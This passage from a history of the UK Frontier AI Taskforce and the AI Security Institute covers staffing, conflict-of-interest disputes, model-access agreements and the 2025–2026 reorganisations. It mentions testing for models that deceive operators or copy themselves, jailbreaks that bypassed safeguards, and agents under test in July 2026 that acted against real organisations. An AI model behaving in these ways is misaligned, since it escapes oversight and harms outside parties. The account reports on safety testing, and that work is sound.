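The total years of experience are much less useful for judging the team's size. In September, ten experts had 50 years between them, an average of five each. By early February the institute had 23 technical researchers, who averaged about seven years each if the 168 years belonged to the same people. The number of researchers had a little more than doubled, while the total years had more than tripled. When Hogarth wrote in October that he had "tripled the capacity" of the team, he was counting years, and much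 of the increase probably came from hiring more senior people.

It is also unclear how Hogarth counted part-time staff. For June he counted only researchers whom the department employed full time, but the later totals cover a team whose research director, Gal, also had a job at Oxford. Those totals may include Gal's whole career, even though he worked for the government only part of the week. Hogarth did not explain whether he had subtracted Krueger and Chowdhury from the January figure. He also did not define frontier research, and someone with ten years in machine learning might have spent most of them on systems quite unlike ChatGPT.

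This total also rises without any hiring. Twenty-three researchers together gain almost six years of experience every three months, so time alone could explain up to a third of the 18 years Hogarth added between November and January.

Most importantly, the team's combined years of experience could not show whether the public was getting what it paid for, which was tests that found real dangers and companies that fixed them. By January 2025 the taskforce's successor had tested 16 models, TIME reported, but it had not yet proved that its testing made AI systems safer. By May 2024 Hogarth had switched to counting people, and the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) lists more than 30 technical researchers and gives no total for years of experience. The institute, now the AI Security Institute, had over 100 technical staff by October 2026, ten times the number of experts Hogarth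 had in September 2023.

### The dispute over priorities

Critics soon complained that the taskforce had recruited too many people who worried about catastrophe. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a briefing by a journalism non-profit, called the group "riddled with conflicts of interest". It pointed to links with large technology companies and with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The movement's donors have funded a lot of research on catastrophic AI risk. Like the critics of the pause letter, The Citizens argued that talk of a distant apocalypse suited the technology companies.

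Its best evidence concerned Christiano. He had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and he sat on the taskforce's advisory board while ARC, the organisation he co-founded, was one of its partners. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reported that DSIT did not respond when journalists asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and did not explain how its conflict of interest policy worked in practice. These were reasonable questions because the taskforce would be testing OpenAI's models, and the department should have answered them.

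The case against the others was weaker. Bengio's institute in Montreal had received about $10 million from Google over several years, but he was a leading critic of the race between companies and had no obvious need to please them. Byline Times reported that Krueger had "personally received" about $2.3 million from effective altruist funders. The grants listed by The Citizens do add up to that, but such grants normally pay for a laboratory's research and students rather than a salary. Funding from people who fear catastrophe may still influence which questions a scientist studies.

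Peers asked who was missing from the advisory board. Baroness Harding noted that it had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth had just praised the public expertise behind the Warnock report, which led to Britain's law on embryo research, and she reminded him that Mary Warnock was a philosopher. He asked for patience, promised further appointments and pointed to Stokes-Lampard as a different kind of voice. He also defended his narrow focus with a lesson from business: "If you try to do everything at once, you tend to do nothing."

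On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), published an open letter to Sunak. They complained that the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*). Their own examples of harm included people who lost their jobs because of an algorithm or were unfairly profiled when they applied for a loan. Their criticism of the summit also applied fairly well to the taskforce, since such harms mostly come from ordinary systems far from the frontier. The TUC had already set up its own AI taskforce in September to draft a law protecting workers.

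The complaint also came from the right. In *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*, published on the website ConservativeHome, Kuszynski (2023) accused the summit of abandoning "real-world concerns". According to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, the government had also quietly dismissed eight independent experts who had once expected to scrutinise how public bodies used algorithms. It did this while hiring people to study future uses of AI.

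The taskforce was also concerned with less extreme harms, so "apocalypse" describes its work poorly. Hogarth's example for the peers was WannaCry, a ransomware attack that he said had disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts and cost £90 million. Such attacks were already happening, and better AI was likely to make them easier. The taskforce had included the Collective Intelligence Project among its first partners and had made societal harm one of four themes for its demonstrations at the summit. Some people who feared extinction thought the taskforce was neglecting their concerns. The forum post on the taskforce called it "a shame" that neither the taskforce nor the summit addressed existential risk.

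The critics were mostly right about the order of priorities, which Hogarth openly admitted. Only one of the 11 partners worked mainly on social effects, and the specialist he hired for the subject had left by February. Summerfield's appointment kept the work going, and the institute later invited applications for research grants on it. But in February 2025, when the government said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", Hogarth told reporters that its focus "from the start has been on security", according to Fortune (2025).

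## Becoming the AI Safety Institute, and what followed to 2026

The taskforce began as a temporary body with start-up funding. On 26 October 2023, six days before the AI Safety Summit opened, Rishi Sunak announced a permanent AI Safety Institute for Britain. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), delivered at the Royal Society, he called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology and said it would have been easier to give a speech about its opportunities.

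Sunak repeated Hogarth's argument from September that governments should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework", Tech Monitor reported. He conceded that the gravest risks were uncertain and that some experts thought they would never materialise, according to a transcript, *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*. But he thought leaders had a duty to act because so many leading developers had warned of these risks. His argument relied heavily on the companies' own warnings, which critics of the summit considered self-serving.

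About 150 people attended the summit at Bletchley Park, which opened with demonstrations by the taskforce. Hogarth wrote that the aim was to "ground the discussion in the evidence". For the same reason, the government had just published a paper on AI risk that included previously classified information. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration stating that AI "poses significant risks". According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants thought misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability were particularly pressing.

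Hogarth later credited this work with getting the companies to let governments test their models and persuading Sunak to make the taskforce permanent. The demonstrations themselves cannot have caused Sunak's decision, because he had announced the institute the week before. At most they helped justify it to the other governments present.

### What the institute could and could not do

On 2 November 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" to Britain and the rest of humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. It would test advanced AI systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public.

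Researchers would test whether a system could help someone commit a cyberattack or make a weapon, and how easily a determined user could get round its safeguards. They would also test for harm to society, including biased answers and manipulation, and for abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

The institute was not a regulator. It would not declare any system "safe", and companies would still decide what to release. The refusal to certify models was scientifically sound. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but a failed attempt proves much less, since a better prompt or an extra tool might succeed. Giving the institute no say over releases was a political choice, which meant it could discover a serious danger and be unable to keep the model off the market.

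In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan (2023) explained why the state should do the testing. Some tests need very sensitive national security knowledge, and private testers who ran them might get into legal trouble. She also thought governments would never write good rules for AI unless they understood it better.

Prominent people in AI praised the new body, and Hogarth quoted several of them in his February 2024 report. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, though both had little to fear from an institute that could not overrule them. The support of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, is more interesting because he was a well-known sceptic about AI catastrophe. He hoped the institute would bring "hard data" to a field full of "wild speculations".

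The government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024-25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. The AI Security Institute now puts its funding at £66 million a year, so it receives as much as the taskforce's original £100 million about every eighteen months. It also has priority access to the country's public AI supercomputers. However, the institute remained part of DSIT, and its survival depended on ministers' continued support.

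### The adoption work

The institute took over only the taskforce's safety research and testing. Two jobs had dominated the April announcement: finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. Both stayed in DSIT as "policy functions". Most coverage of the summit was about testing, but *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023), an article for civil servants, opened with this division of work.

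Ministers had expected the first pilots in public services within six months of April, a deadline that passed nine days before they published the founding document. It mentions NHS trials of AI for detecting breast cancer, but does not connect them with the taskforce. Hogarth's reports of February and May 2024 do not mention any pilots. The taskforce probably never ran the pilots ministers had promised, although other parts of government were trying out AI at the time.

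Separating the two jobs made sense. A team responsible for getting AI into hospitals has a reason to play down the technology's faults, and the researchers Hogarth had hired were experts in testing models rather than in running public services. But the taskforce's successor was no longer responsible for most of what ministers had said in April 2023 the taskforce was for.

### Getting access to the models

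The institute's work depended on companies letting it examine their models, ideally before release, when problems could still be fixed. In June 2023 the companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access. That promise did not automatically apply to the institute, and in November the government wrote only that it would "seek" the same access for it.

Ministers won a broader promise at the summit. According to Hogarth, nine leading companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. But the terms were loose. The UK government first described the deal as "state-led testing" before release, but further on said that companies would "support" testing that was "appropriate" and independent. It did not specify how long testers would have, how deeply they could probe a model, or what a company had to do if testers found a problem. Perrigo (2023),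 in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, also found the announcement short on detail.

The agreement was also voluntary. Sunak thought "binding requirements" would probably be necessary one day, but that it was time to move quickly without laws, according to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*. Several summit participants had wanted to make such commitments legally binding eventually.

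In February 2024 Hogarth reported that the institute had begun testing "models from leading AI companies" before release. But that spring the Center for AI Safety (2024), an American non-profit that had partnered with the taskforce, summarised reporting by Politico that only Google DeepMind had shared its models with the institute before releasing them, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the Center for AI Safety called the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving the institute time to test it first.

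Jack Clark of Anthropic had urged the taskforce in July 2023 to concentrate on evaluating the most advanced models. He now called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". It is difficult because a company may finish a model only shortly before launch, and each week of outside testing gives its rivals a chance to catch up, but the companies knew this when they made the agreement at Bletchley.

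In its headline, the newsletter accused the companies of failing to uphold their commitments. The accusation is fair to the spirit of the summit, where the companies let Sunak announce that governments would test their models. It is harder to prove from the wording of the commitments, because a company could say that it supported "appropriate" testing and that a particular test had not been practical.

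Hogarth's next update, the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), came out in May. He wrote of "real engagement" from the companies, but his only specific example was one frontier model that the institute had tested before release. This fits the press reports fairly well.

The institute published its first test results at the same time. It had run the tests in April on language models that were already public, so the results did not show whether companies were giving it early access. The models could provide some knowledge with both good and harmful uses, but struggled in other areas. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions, got past their safeguards. The institute also released its testing software, Inspect, free for anyone to use, and announced an office in San Francisco, near the American companies.

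Access improved after that, and the institute now lists early access to leading models among its main resources. In September 2026, however, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

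Anthropic had already withheld its model Mythos 5.1 from the institute. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. The Straits Times, citing the Telegraph, reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) that the White House dropped its request in October. The restriction had lasted 17 days.

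No British law had closed this gap by mid-November 2026. The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate the most powerful models but had not yet done so. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), ministers proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October 2026 that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. On 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) still listed the "lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in the rules on AI.

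Such a law would help most against a reluctant company that wants to sell its products in Britain, and less in a dispute like September's, where an American company would have to choose between British law and its own government's wishes.

### From safety to security

In February 2025 the institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, called the change "the logical next step" in responsible AI development and said it would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". He also said the institute's expertise would help the country deal with people who wanted to misuse the technology.

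Kyle made the announcement in the same week as an AI summit in Paris, where the American Vice-President, JD Vance, had said he was there to discuss "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. Fortune wrote that Kyle struck "a very similar note". The timing makes it plausible that ministers wanted to please Washington, but does not prove it. Concentrating on crime and national security also suited a government that hoped AI would bring growth, and much of the institute's work already covered those subjects.

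It was clearer that the institute had given up its work on bias. Hogarth's defence that security had been the focus from the start is hard to reconcile with the founding document, which included "biased outputs" and "systemic discrimination" in its testing plans. The groups that had complained in 2023 about neglect of everyday harms now had a stronger case.

People who worried about losing control of AI had less reason to object. In a written statement that month (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the government accepted that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute still studies whether AI systems can evade human control. It also kept some research on society, including a large study in Science of how chatbots persuade people.

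### The 2026 reorganisation

In July 2026 Andy Burnham's Labour government abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments. The institute went to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in public services, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. AI testing and adoption, which ministers had split into separate jobs within DSIT in November 2023, therefore stayed in the same department.

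Burnham also created a new AI Taskforce, separate from the institute, in the office that supports the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It is meant to lead the government's overall strategy and "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth, prosperity and public services. This role is much closer to the April 2023 plan for the Foundation Model Taskforce than anything the institute does.

Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur who had advised the government on AI and helped set up the institute, became its director in August. He replaced the interim director, Adam Beaumont, who returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer.

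In September Jade Leung, whom Hogarth recruited in 2023, became the institute's vice-chair. She also became security adviser to the new AI Taskforce. She gave up her full-time jobs as the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Hogarth is very probably still chair in December 2026. The AI Security Institute names him as chair on a web page that also lists de Zoete and Leung in their new posts, so he was still chair after 23 September. But the last term listed in DSIT's February 2025 register of his interests ended on 9 December 2025, and no public source shows when ministers extended his appointment or for how long. He also agreed the terms for handling his investments with a department that no longer exists. The Cabinet Office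 should publish a new register.

### The institute's record under scrutiny

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, called the institute "highly effective". It had found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release and attracted talented people to government despite paying less than companies. Other countries' institutes and independent testers, including some in the United States, use Inspect. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. The number of vulnerabilities comes from DSIT's own annual report, but the spread of Inspect is good evidence that outside experts find the institute's work useful.

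Some of the AI Security Institute's best research does not depend on the companies' cooperation. It compared the hacking abilities of closed models, which companies run on their own computers, with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Recent open models performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If that continues, a dangerous ability that testers find in a closed model could be available to almost anyone within about half a year, and the company's safeguards on the original would then matter much less.

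Critics of the institute in 2026 mostly objected to its lack of power. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether it was still "fit for purpose" as calls for regulation grew. The institute kept Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments, but was following "a delicate path". The Commons committee's ten gaps included no power to stop a dangerous system, no mandatory incident reporting, and no independent checks on companies' safety claims. Most of these criticisms apply to ministers rather than the institute, because ministers chose in 2023 to create a testing body without a regulator behind it. According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, the government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

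A more direct criticism is that the institute failed to control AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, during its own tests. It disclosed that in July 2026 agents it was testing had acted against real organisations. Some risk is unavoidable, because a test of an agent's hacking ability has to be realistic to be of much use, and AI companies had similar accidents that summer. But the institute exists partly to judge whether others can keep such systems under control, so its own failure to do so damages its authority. It deserves credit for disclosing the incident.

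People also disagree about what the institute should do next. Cavanaugh and Camilleri thought it could no longer count on privileged access to models. They wanted it to help build a British industry of private AI testers and to research ways of verifying what AI systems and their developers do. They warned it against leading the adoption of AI in public services, the job the taskforce had dropped in 2023, because that would overstretch its technical staff.

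On 29 November the institute's leaders, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister about companies that were using AI to build their next models (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, in an exchange published by Byrne (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. Hogarth had made much the same argument as a private investor in April 2023.

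Burnham called the institute "a global asset" and credited Sunak, a Conservative, with founding it. He then set out four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI as a force for good. Independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories, he said, which would give them closer access than the taskforce ever had. He presented the principles as the start of a conversation that Britain would lead when it takes over the G20 presidency.
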